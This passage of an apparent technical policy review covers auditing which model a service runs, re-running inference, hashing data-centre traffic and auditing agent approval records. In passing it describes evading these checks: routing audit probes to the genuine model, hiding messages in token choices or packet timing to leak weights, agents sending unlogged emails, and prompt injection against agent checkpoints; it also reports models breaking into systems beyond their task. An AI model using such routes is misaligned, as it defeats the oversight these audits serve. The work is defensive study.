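This does not mean that settings generally matter more than weights. Two of these three versions are supposed to behave like the original, and models rarely have reason to refuse coding tasks. Two other altered versions, one fine-tuned for work as an agent and one trained to imitate another model's reasoning, stood out in every audit, while the added system prompts hardly changed how the agent worked. The measurement does, however, rule out using the size of a change in behaviour to judge whether the weights have changed. Lu and colleagues tried this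 by accepting every service within a certain distance of the default. When they set the distance just large enough for all nine configurations to pass, the test caught none of the three altered versions and flagged only 26.3% of the audits of all substitutes.

Changes to the software around a model can have even larger effects. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects comparisons in which the model stays the same but its "harness", the software between the model and the things it acts on, changes. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 mobile programming tasks with one harness and 12% with another, although the two runs may not have used the same amount of computation. In a more controlled comparison on 169 tasks, a set of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The harness can also affect safety. OpenAI reported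 that, in preliminary experiments with a single evaluation, its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt of its products, compared with its research set-up.

### Why more auditing made the errors worse

Collecting more data to check whether a result is a fluke makes false accusations more common if the auditor compares services only with the default configuration. When Lu and colleagues did this using their own scores, the average rate of false accusations for the three open-weight models they studied rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four.

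Suppose a model's answers average 100 words in the default configuration and 104 words with an added system prompt, with a standard deviation of 20 words in both cases. With 25 answers, the standard error of the average is 20/√25 = 4 words, so a difference of 4 words could easily be chance. With 400 answers, the standard error is 20/√400 = 1 word, so the same difference is four standard errors and the auditor rejects the claim.

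Lu and colleagues prove this in general. Let P(M, g) be the distribution of answers from model M in configuration g, and let g₀ be the reference configuration. If P(M, g) differs from P(M, g₀) at all, and the test can detect that difference given enough data, then

Pr(the auditor rejects an honest service in g) → 1 as the number of observations grows

The extra data make the auditor more certain that the service differs from the reference, which it does, but they don't correct the mistaken assumption that an honest service would match the reference.

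An auditor could instead check only traits that no setting affects. But then a substitute model that shares those traits would pass, even if it differed greatly from the genuine model in other ways.

### Making the configurations part of the claim

Lu and colleagues solve this by changing the provider's claim to a pair (M, G), where M is the model and G = {g₁, …, gₘ} is a finite list of permitted configurations. Each configuration fixes the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the provider's system prompt and added context, and the number format of the weights. A provider is honest if it runs M in one of these configurations throughout the audit, and it doesn't have to tell the auditor which one.

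The auditor first runs the genuine model in every configuration on the list, with 4 to 16 batches of tasks for each. A batch contains three coding tasks, and the agent does each task twice under slightly different conditions. For one task, for example, the first attempt to run the code's tests fails for a temporary reason in one run but not the other.

The auditor then compares the service with each configuration in turn. To do this, a program mixes the service's scores with those from the configuration, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and repeats this 1,999 times. The p-value is the share of divisions, counting the real one, with a difference at least as large as the real one. If 9 of the random divisions reach it, the p-value is (9 + 1)/2,000 = 0.005. The auditor rejects the claim only if

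max p(g) ≤ 0.05, taken over all g in G

Under this rule, an honest service is accused in at most 5% of audits, even if the configurations are very far apart. The service is in one of the configurations, and the p-value for that one is 0.05 or less in at most 5% of audits. A single p-value above 0.05 is enough for the service to pass, so the other p-values can't cause a false accusation. Collecting more data no longer increases the risk.

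The coding work alone is not enough to catch the closest substitutes, so the auditor also asks questions that are more sensitive to the weights, and requires a single configuration to explain all the evidence. For example, a service's coding work might fit only configuration 1, while its answers to the extra questions fit only configuration 2. The service would pass if the auditor checked each kind of evidence separately. Under the combined check, the auditor rejects the claim because no single configuration fits both. When Lu and colleagues ran the 4-bit model in a permitted configuration, they caught it in 66.7% of audits with separate checks and in every audit with the combined check.

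For Qwen3.5-27B, the method rejected 1.4% of honest services and caught all the substitutes. If it had compared services with only the default configuration, using the same kind of coding evidence, it would have rejected 68.6% of the honest ones. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Across 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks, the method rejected between 0 and 7.1% of honest services, and the higher rates were compatible with a true rate of 5%. It caught every substitute except some versions of a model called Devstral, mainly those that the researchers had mixed with a little of its predecessor's weights.

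The guarantee holds only if the genuine model runs the same way during calibration and the audit. For one official 8-bit version, the method rejected 25% of honest audits, probably because of small differences in the software that ran it. A dishonest provider could also try to recognise the extra questions, which do not look like coding work, and send them to the genuine model. When Lu and colleagues simulated this for half of one set of questions, the detection rate for the 4-bit model fell from 100% to 15%. They staged all the substitutions themselves and did not accuse any real company.

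### A finite list, fixed in advance

The provider and its customers have to agree on the list before the audit. A provider that uses an unlisted configuration, such as an unusually high temperature (more randomness in the choice of words), may fail even though it runs the right model. For a numerical setting like temperature, the list can contain closely spaced values. System prompts can't be covered this way, and Lu and colleagues' list for Qwen3.5-27B contains two. Lu and colleagues also prove that adding entries can lower the best achievable chance of catching a substitute but never raise it, because each new entry is another configuration the substitute might resemble.

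An audit can fail a developer's own service if its list of legitimate configurations is incomplete. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 ordinary commercial services that offered one of two published models. Its method measures how improbable each answer is under the genuine model, adjusts for the provider's temperature, and compares the number of answers that remain very improbable with a threshold based on a list of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. None of the 26 services failed more than 6.9% of its audits. But when the researchers removed the penalties on repeated words from the list, the developer's own service failed 26.9% of its audits with short answers.

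A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The list included a configuration with a system prompt, but its wording was presumably different from the service's.

System prompts can also change without the company's approval. Elon Musk's company xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that someone made an unauthorised change on 14 May 2025 to the prompt its chatbot Grok used on the social network X. The new prompt instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok had been replying to users with posts about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change violated its policies and that it would publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

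Grok posted extremist remarks two months later, and xAI again traced the cause to something outside the weights. It blamed an update to other code that was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted by NDTV). The company had run experiments to find the instructions responsible. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Grok's account identified three passages. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

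If the company's own accounts are accurate, a record of Grok's weights would have been the same before and after each change. Coding tasks might not have exposed the changes either, since a chatbot is unlikely to discuss South Africa or imitate an angry user while coding.

### From behaviour to authority

All these audits test which model is behind a service. Lu and colleagues' experiment covers only services for writing code, and it does not measure how much authority anyone has given the model. An auditor who sent test files to the benefits agency's offices A and B would find only chance differences between the drafts, since the offices differ only in what happens to a draft afterwards.

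The audit also does not cover the difference between the two offices, which is in their rules on which actions need a person's approval. Gertler and colleagues treat these rules as part of the harness. In Lu and colleagues' method, the auditor supplies the harness so that every service does the same work under the same conditions. The audit therefore does not test the approval rules that a real customer uses.

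An approval rule might sometimes affect the model's answers. If office A's system prompt said that an official would review every draft, the model might flag more doubts for the official to resolve, and an auditor might notice the difference. But office B could use the same prompt and still let the drafts take effect without review.

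## Checking deployment in data centres by recording and re-running inference

An auditor who can only send test tasks has to guess from the answers which model a service is running. A cooperating provider could supply better evidence by sharing records of the questions its model received and the answers it gave. The Verifier could then check inference much as proof-of-learning checks training, by repeating some of the computation and comparing the results.

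Baker and colleagues argue that methods for verifying training also apply to large-scale inference. In their view, most of the work is the same for every rule, because the Verifier always finds out which models, data and code the Prover used and then runs tests on them. The Verifier can then check any deployment rule that can be stated as a measurable property of models, data or code. If a rule requires certain requests to be blocked, the Verifier tests inputs and outputs. If a treaty forbids further deployment of a risky model, the Verifier checks that the model produces no new outputs. If it obliges a country to share a model with others, the Verifier checks that the answers they receive come from that model.

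Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, even though they assume that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They rate rules on computations in data centres, including deployment, as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, the same effort would improve the rating only from "very limited" to "limited". The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks inspectors could verify some facts now or soon, such as how much computing power goes to training and to inference, and whether a developer follows its announced safety procedures.

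### Inference plans, transcripts and proofs

Harack and colleagues adapt three ideas from the verification of training. One is the inference plan, which sets out in advance how an operator will run a model. It can contain the model's fingerprint, the identity of the chips, the topics the model may address, limits on computing power or length, and separate rules for different kinds of user. A plan that names only the model and the chips is enough to enforce a rule that operators may run only models whose training passed the required checks. A fuller plan could forbid questions about biological weapons, or allow only approved security firms to ask about security holes.

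An inference transcript contains at least the model's fingerprint, the input, the output and some metadata. A proof of inference is evidence that the transcript is correct, meaning that the fingerprinted model produced that output from that input.

For the benefits agency, the transcript of a case would contain the system prompt, application form, medical letters and draft decision, which is far more than a training log or a ledger of loaded models contains. A complete transcript of Grok's inference would also have contained the changed instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's offensive posts, because they were part of the model's input.

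The Verifier can examine the plan before the chips start work, have a program apply the rules while the model is answering, or study the transcripts afterwards in a separate facility. The two governments might also agree that inspectors will see each transcript only after its contents have become less sensitive.

### Getting the same answer twice

A zero-knowledge proof of every answer would give the most certainty, but it takes too long. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Liang and colleagues' 2026 system is faster, but still too slow for a service that answers thousands of questions a second. Chips that sign a statement about each answer would be fast enough, but the Verifier would have to trust them.

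Re-running the model takes less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof. But the same input doesn't always give the same answer, even with all deliberate randomness switched off. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. As in training, the order of additions affects the rounding, and in inference this order often depends on how many other requests the chips are handling.

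Baker and colleagues list six causes of such differences and a remedy for each:

- Sampling programs choose words at random. The Prover can record the seed from which the program derives its random numbers.
- Some models route each word to a few of many sub-networks, and the choice can depend on which sub-networks other users' requests are occupying. The Verifier can re-run the whole batch of requests together.
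- Rounding depends on the order of additions. Whole numbers avoid this, because their sums are exact.
- Whole numbers can exceed the range a chip can store. Suppose the range is −128 to 127 and the chip cuts off anything higher. Then 127 + 50 − 50 gives 77 if the chip adds first and 127 if it subtracts first. If numbers wrap round from the top of the range to the bottom instead, both orders give 127.
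- Some steps involve division, so both sides need the same rounding procedure.
- Hardware occasionally makes a mistake. The studies that Baker and colleagues cite found at most one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of operation, so it is enough to repeat a computation whose result looks badly wrong.

They conclude that exact replication is feasible. But it requires the Prover and the Verifier to agree on many technical details, and commercial providers use different chips and software. Karvonen and colleagues therefore designed a test that tolerates small differences.

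Their main method, Token-DiFR, makes use of how a model picks its words. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The sampling program adds a random number to each score and selects the token with the highest total. If the Verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same random numbers, so any remaining disagreement must come from the scores. For each token in the transcript, the Verifier calculates

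δ = (ℓ[v] + T · g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T · g[c])

Here c is the token the Prover claims the model chose, and v is the token the Verifier's copy would have chosen. ℓ stands for the Verifier's scores, g for the random numbers and T for the temperature. If c and v are the same token, δ is zero.

Suppose the Verifier's copy gives "grant" a score of 1.5 and "refuse" a score of 2.0. At a temperature of 1, the seed adds 0.9 to "grant" and 0.1 to "refuse", so "grant" has the higher total, 2.4 to 2.1. If the transcript contains "refuse" at this point, δ is 0.3. A single gap of this size could be due to rounding, so the Verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from runs it knows to be honest.

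The Verifier feeds the prompt and the complete recorded answer into the model, which computes the scores for all positions together. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again one token at a time. It also prevents an early difference from changing the rest of the answer, because the Verifier judges each token using the text that the Prover recorded.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each configuration. Honest providers and the Verifier chose the same token more than 98% of the time. When a provider secretly used 4-bit weights, 300 tokens could be enough to separate its answers almost perfectly from honest ones. Detecting a subtler saving, storing the model's intermediate results for earlier words in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens on the two smaller models. On the largest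 model, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when honest providers used different chips. With matching chips and software, it could detect this change within a few thousand tokens.

Tests that don't use the sampling seed are easier to fool. One simple test measures how probable the answers are under the genuine model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a model with 4-bit weights until its answers were, on average, as probable as the genuine model's. This did not fool Token-DiFR, because a known seed usually leaves only one acceptable token at each step.

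A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs fewer tokens but more cooperation. While the model is running, the Prover compresses its activations, thousands of numbers per token, into as few as two to 32 by multiplying them by a random matrix P. The Verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance

d = ‖P a − P â‖

where a stands for the Prover's activations and â for the Verifier's. This detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from just two tokens. However, it shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A Prover could have a person or another model write an answer, run it through the declared model afterwards, and pass. Token-DiFR covers the choice of words as well.

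Both methods require access to the weights, so a Verifier checking a secret model would need a facility that both sides trust. Token-DiFR also requires the seeds and the provider's exact sampling procedure. Without the seeds, a customer can still test the service at a temperature of zero, where sampling is not random, but a dishonest provider could run the genuine model for those requests only. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes several words and the large one accepts or rejects them.

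### Recording everything that leaves the building

Re-running can confirm the transcripts the Prover hands over, but a dishonest Prover would withhold incriminating ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to prevent this. The device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and computes hashes of everything that passes through.

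The Verifier receives the hashes, and the Prover stores the data. Months later, the Verifier can pick any hash and demand the data it was computed from. The Prover takes the data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the hash and re-runs the inference. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar design, in which the facility, like Shavit's trusted cluster, reveals only an agreed statement.

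To answer such a demand, the Prover has to know which hash covers which answers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. If the Verifier picks the first hash, the Prover has to submit both prompts with their answers and reproduce the 150-packet stream exactly.

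Rival governments would not trust each other's chips, so the design avoids any processor that both must trust. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives. The Prover can then compute the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

A Prover might also hide messages in the technical fields of a packet or in the timing between packets. To prevent this, the device sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the free fields with random numbers. So that neither side controls these numbers, each commits to its own before seeing the other's. The device then combines the two by writing a 1 where their digits differ and a 0 where they match, so 1011 from the Prover and 0110 from the Verifier give 1101.

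Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that for a data centre with 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second, the Prover would need 1,260 petabytes to store a year of traffic. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every token travels separately in a 200-character wrapper.

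The harder problem is that if re-running tolerates small deviations in the answers, a Prover can choose them to spell out a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte of model weights in under three days. Exact replication would prevent this, and they note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes inference on a leading model deterministic, supposedly with little loss of speed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output token. A token predicted with certainty can't carry a hidden message, while a free choice between two equally likely tokens can carry one bit.

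Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a Prover could signal about 1,000 bits a day just by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. That is far too little to steal a model, but enough to send 1,000 secret "grant" or "refuse" decisions, since each may need only one bit. They regard secret computation with tiny outputs as the main remaining risk and would use other sensors inside the data centre to counter it.

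Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored cables, and it does not specify how to judge whether a re-run computation was allowed.

### How many records to check

Re-running every answer would be expensive, so Harack and colleagues suggest random checks. The Prover first commits to all its records, and only then does the Verifier choose which to open. As in *SciCheck*'s checks of training runs, the chance of finding at least one false record is

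1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the share of false records and k the number of records that the Verifier checks. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of the records are false. Since 0.999 to the power of 3,200 is about 0.04, the Verifier has a 96% chance of catching the Prover. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula. The same 3,200 checks are therefore as effective for a service with a billion answers as for one with a million.

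Recording and re-running inference works well against violations that are only worthwhile on a large scale. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to use it for a large share of its customers, and a secret training run occupies many chips for a long time.

Random checking works badly if a single answer can do serious harm. Suppose a service produces ten million records a day, and one of them contains instructions for a biological weapon. The chance that 3,200 random checks include it is about 0.03%. If one such record appeared every day for a year, and the Verifier made 3,200 checks each day, the chance of finding at least one of the 365 would be about 11%. To have a 95% chance of finding the one record on a given day, the Verifier would have to check 9.5 million records.

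Automatically testing every record avoids this problem, because the program examines the record of a violation however rare it is. This works only if the violation is visible in the record and a program can recognise it quickly enough, and with little enough computation, to examine all the traffic. Harack and colleagues suggest that an inference plan could require every request to pass such tests, some of which might use AI.

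The Verifier must also be sure that the test ran every time. If the Prover can switch the test off, random checks would probably reveal that it was off for a whole day, but not for a single request. The hardware would therefore have to block any answer that has not passed the test.

Even then, the program will make mistakes. If it recognises 99% of forbidden records and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted ones, it will probably catch the dangerous answer among the ten million, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. A slower, more thorough test could then check only the flagged records.

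The benefits agency's office B would not need such a search, because the draft in every file there takes effect unless an official objects in time. If nine out of ten refusals became final without an official's decision, and the case records showed who had decided each one, three random checks would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one such refusal.

### Why deployment is harder to check than training

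Harack and colleagues give four reasons why deployment is generally harder to regulate than development:

- People use models in many ways, in many places and on many kinds of equipment.
- The Verifier is likely to need more private or secret information.
- A relatively small amount of use might be enough for something dangerous, such as creating a biological or cyber weapon, so the Verifier has to examine a large share of it closely.
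- Most existing methods of verifying inference are many times slower than the inference itself.

The objection about speed has weakened since it was made in July 2025. DiFR, which followed a few months later, checks an answer faster than the model can generate it, at least where the Verifier has access to the weights and seeds. Automatic tests can deal with rare violations that are visible in the text. The problems of privacy and varied use remain.

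Transcripts of the agency's work would contain medical letters from people who never agreed to an inspection. A trusted facility can stop inspectors from reading them, but somebody still has to store them, and some AI companies promise customers that they will keep no data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the records for only a few days, keeping them in the customer's own country, or letting large customers keep their own logs. Another option is to store only a sample. The Prover would send the Verifier hashes of all its records, and the Verifier would choose which records to keep without seeing their contents.

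They also suggest letting customers with small amounts of data declare that they comply instead of being checked. This exemption makes sense for rules on large-scale use, because a large violation would require an impractical number of customers to lie. But a rule on delegation could be aimed at organisations with little data, which the exemption would leave unchecked.

Important decisions can require very little computation. Suppose the agency decides 200,000 cases a year and each draft is 2,000 tokens long. At the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume, a single chip could generate a year's drafts in a little over two days. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to large-scale activities. They note that this protects small users from intrusive checks, but concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even if deployed on a small scale.

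If the agency rented its model from the data centre with 100,000 chips, its drafts for the year would amount to about two seconds of the data centre's output. Random checks of its traffic would almost never include one of the drafts, so the Verifier would have to identify the agency's records and sample from those.

The agency could also download a published model and run it on its own machine. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot verify anything about hardware outside the scheme. This limits any rule on how models are used, but it matters less for a public agency that has agreed to inspections than for a government that wants to conceal its use.

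Suppose the agency runs its model only on monitored chips and the Verifier has every transcript. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes collecting similarly detailed evidence in existing data centres. In an online discussion of the paper, its author says that one can "in principle" use such evidence to screen for any governance objective. A reader replied that a coarser early-warning system, based on recognising the type of workload, was more urgent.

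Checking transcripts cannot detect every kind of misuse, as an example from Harack and colleagues shows. Suppose someone asks a model to find security holes in a piece of software. This may be allowed if the person is a security researcher who wants to close them, but it is misuse if the person is a criminal who wants to break in. The prompt, the answer and every number that the chips compute can be the same in both cases, so no test of the transcript could tell them apart, even if it examined every record and never made a mistake.

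Their partial solution is to let only approved users ask sensitive questions. This requires a reliable way of identifying users, which they leave to others. Approval would help separate the researcher from an unauthorised criminal, but it would not stop an approved researcher from selling the results, because the sale happens after the inference.

Offices A and B are in the same position as these two users, except that they also belong to the same organisation and have the same authorisation. If they use the same model, files, system prompt and seeds, their transcripts are identical. Token-DiFR could show that the declared model generated a particular refusal word for word, but not whether an official had decided to send it.

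The gateway could distinguish the offices if the agency's case-handling software ran inside the monitored data centre. The officials' decisions would then pass through the gateway on their way in, and the payments and refusals on their way out. If the Verifier demanded the data behind a refusal, it would find an official's entry before a refusal by office A, but only the draft and the end of the waiting period before one by office B. This evidence would come from the messages around the model, not from re-running the inference. If the case-handling software ran on an ordinary server elsewhere, the gateway would record only the file going in and the draft coming out.

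Even with the officials' entries, the Verifier would not know whether they had read the drafts. Baker and colleagues also propose methods that rely on people instead of machines, such as staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. They point out that these can help with rules that are not about models, data or code, such as by showing whether most employees follow a company's security procedures. Officials in office A could tell an inspector how long they spend on a file and what happens to colleagues who often overrule the model.

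## Records of what deployed agents do and who approved it

Even if a model runs on a machine inspectors cannot reach, its outputs usually pass through ordinary business systems. A mail server logs each delivery, a bank logs each transfer, and a login system logs who signed in. These records can show what happened to an output, which an inference transcript alone does not. They matter most for AI agents, because an agent sends the email or makes the payment itself instead of preparing it for someone else.

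In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues take the method accountants use to check a company's statements about itself against its records, and adapt it to statements about agents. In their main example, a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them, and says that "a person approves every external email".

### Turning a statement into an auditable claim

Nobody can check that statement as it stands. It doesn't say which period it covers, what counts as approval, or whether a person may approve several emails at once. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it fixes four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

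- the policy that the agent's actions have to meet, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

An auditor can tell that the statement "Our agent is safe" fails this test without opening any files. The firm can pass by stating instead that in March, all of the agent's external emails with attachments met version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires each of these emails to have a "grant", a permission from the firm's authorisation server, which is separate software that decides what each program may do. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve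 a batch.

The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments, but it is now clear which records would settle it. The agent logs its own actions, and the authorisation server logs grants. The mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs deliveries and hashes each attachment.

The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one email violated the policy. It is "supported" if the records demonstrably cover every email from the month and each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

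### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues examine the claim under five states of evidence, A to E. They constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent may send email to any address and that someone has set up an approval step. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true, because the configuration does not record what the agent sent in March. For the same reason, a signed record of the benefits agency's approval rule would not show whether any particular refusal followed the rule.

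In state B, three records agree about one email. The agent's log gives a grant number. According to the server's log, a user named Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, and the hash it computed matches. This email complied with P-7, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March with a grant.

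State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez in the agent's chat window but no grant, and the authorisation server has no matching grant either. If the server's log is complete for that period, this one email contradicts the claim. Alvarez may well have clicked "yes", but the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's own interface, and the policy requires a grant. AIMS, a draft internet standard for identifying agents, also states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

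In state D, the agent's log again shows an email without a grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable, and the auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The auditor can still report the lost log as a separate failing.

In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A reviewer can't reach a verdict on the fourth email until another record shows who sent it, such as a gateway record that identifies the sending program.

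### Why the agent's own log is not enough

The log in state E is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If an outside party holds a copy of a recent hash, it can detect changes to earlier entries. Vendors therefore offer such logs as proof of what an agent did, but a hash chain doesn't reveal actions that were never logged.

Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log and its signatures are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable", however good the cryptography is.

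The gateway's log differs between the two histories because it contains c in only one of them. The entry for c proves that the email went out. To prove that the email lacked approval, the auditor also needs a complete log of grants that contains none for c.

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this argument for the verdict "supported". The first, coverage, requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, for example because a record that the agent doesn't write contains every relevant action. The auditor compares this record with the agent's log, looking for deliveries that the agent didn't log and log entries without a delivery. Authorisation requires independent evidence that a person approved the action, including the details that determine its effect. Approval to "send an email" is too vague if the policy is about who receives which document. Finally, the auditor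 has to check completeness separately from integrity, because a log can be unaltered and still lack entries.

Accountants make similar checks on a company's books. Zhao and colleagues say the difference is that an agent's actions often leave no record outside its own log, and that an agent often records its own approvals. In a 2026 experiment they cite, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

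Meeting all three conditions may still not be enough. For example, the agent might be able to send email without going through the gateway. Zhao and colleagues also have not tested their method on a real audit.

In their model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. Other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server, and they count as independent. That is enough for a manager who wants to know what one team's agent is doing, but a public Verifier who suspects the whole organisation needs records from outside it. At the benefits agency, the bank could confirm the payments and applicants could produce their refusal letters, but these records would not show who made each decision. Officials could sign their decisions using personal cards that hold keys the agency's software cannot copy. This would at least prevent the agency from inventing approvals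 without an official's card.

### What the approver understood

The benefits agency might claim that an official decides every refusal. An auditable version of the claim would be that before an office sent each refusal in March, a signed-in official had entered a decision to refuse for that file. The Verifier would compare the refusals with the log of officials' decisions. If even one of office B's refusals took effect without an entry because nobody objected in time, that would contradict the claim. The Verifier could therefore tell the offices apart without seeing the model, its weights or its prompts.

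Now suppose the manager of office B asks an official to approve the whole list of refusals every evening with one click. Each refusal then has an approval from a signed-in person, so the records support the claim for office B too. Whether they should support it depends on what the agency means by "decides", which is one reason to settle the policy first.

Zhao and colleagues say that even a complete set of records can't establish what the approver understood. The grant in state B shows that someone approved an email through Alvarez's account. It doesn't show whether Alvarez had opened the attachment, knew who the recipient was, or intended the result, and it doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

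Timestamps would help in extreme cases. An official who approved 400 refusals in ten minutes, or one every 1.5 seconds, could not have read the files. If the approvals took 40 hours, or six minutes per file, the official might have read each file carefully or just clicked "approve" between other tasks.

Asking for a separate approval for each action would not necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues warn that it may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a computer suggests. A person who approves one well-defined batch of actions may pay more attention than one who clicks "yes" 50 times a day, and the batch is just as easy to audit.

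These records also cannot show whether an agent followed some policies, because compliance depends on the meaning of what it sent. The gateway can show which document the agent sent and to whom, but if a rule forbids disclosing "identifying information," someone must judge whether the document reveals any.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets logging and oversight requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias.

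Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set new dates. The law firm White & Case summarises them in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, law enforcement and access to essential public services. These systems would probably include a model that drafts decisions on disability benefits. For AI that serves as a safety component of a product, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. Zhao and colleagues give the same two dates, citing the regulation.

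Article 12 requires that a system can record events, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The agent's log in state E is also an automatic recording of events, even though it omits the fourth email. Article 14 concerns the overseer's understanding, and a log of approvals isn't evidence of that. Technical standards for logging may fill some of the gaps, but an international one (ISO/IEC 24970) and a European one (prEN 18229-1) were still awaiting approval in September 2026.

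### Checking the agent before it runs

An audit finds a violation only after the email has gone out. Several designs intervene earlier, and one approach is to check an agent's components before it can act. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, describe a checkpoint for agents that work across organisations. It checks the agent's identity and certificate, then whether the running model is the approved one, the tools contain the approved code, and the hash of the system prompt matches the approved hash. If any check fails, the checkpoint refuses the request before the model runs. A check like this could have caught the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, unless whoever made the change could also update the approved hash.

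Nguyen and Husain tested the system in a simulated group of eight organisations, each with agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid. They tried fourteen kinds of attack with five language models, usually in 75 trials per attack, and a panel of five models judged whether each attack had failed. Switching on the configuration check raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% when the attacker secretly replaced an agent's model, from 27% to 100% when the attacker altered the system prompt, and from 81% to 100% when the attacker replaced a tool with a malicious version.

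The check relies on measurements that, in the software Nguyen and Husain released, come from the computer that runs the agent, so an operator who controls that computer could falsify them. Special hardware could make falsification harder, but they have not built that part. Their system also keeps a signed hash chain of the agents' actions, but the chain doesn't reveal deletions from its end because nothing records how long it should be.

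Even with truthful measurements, an approved agent can take part in an action that nobody authorised. In one example, an agent from one organisation asked another organisation to mark a student as having graduated. The request passed the checks on identity, certificate and configuration because nothing about the agent was false. A separate rule stopped the change, because it allowed outsiders to read an organisation's records but not alter them. Adding rules on individual actions raised the share of such attacks stopped from 16% to 71%. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a text that the agent reads. The system stopped about half of these attacks with or without the configuration check, since the agent's own prompt remained unchanged.

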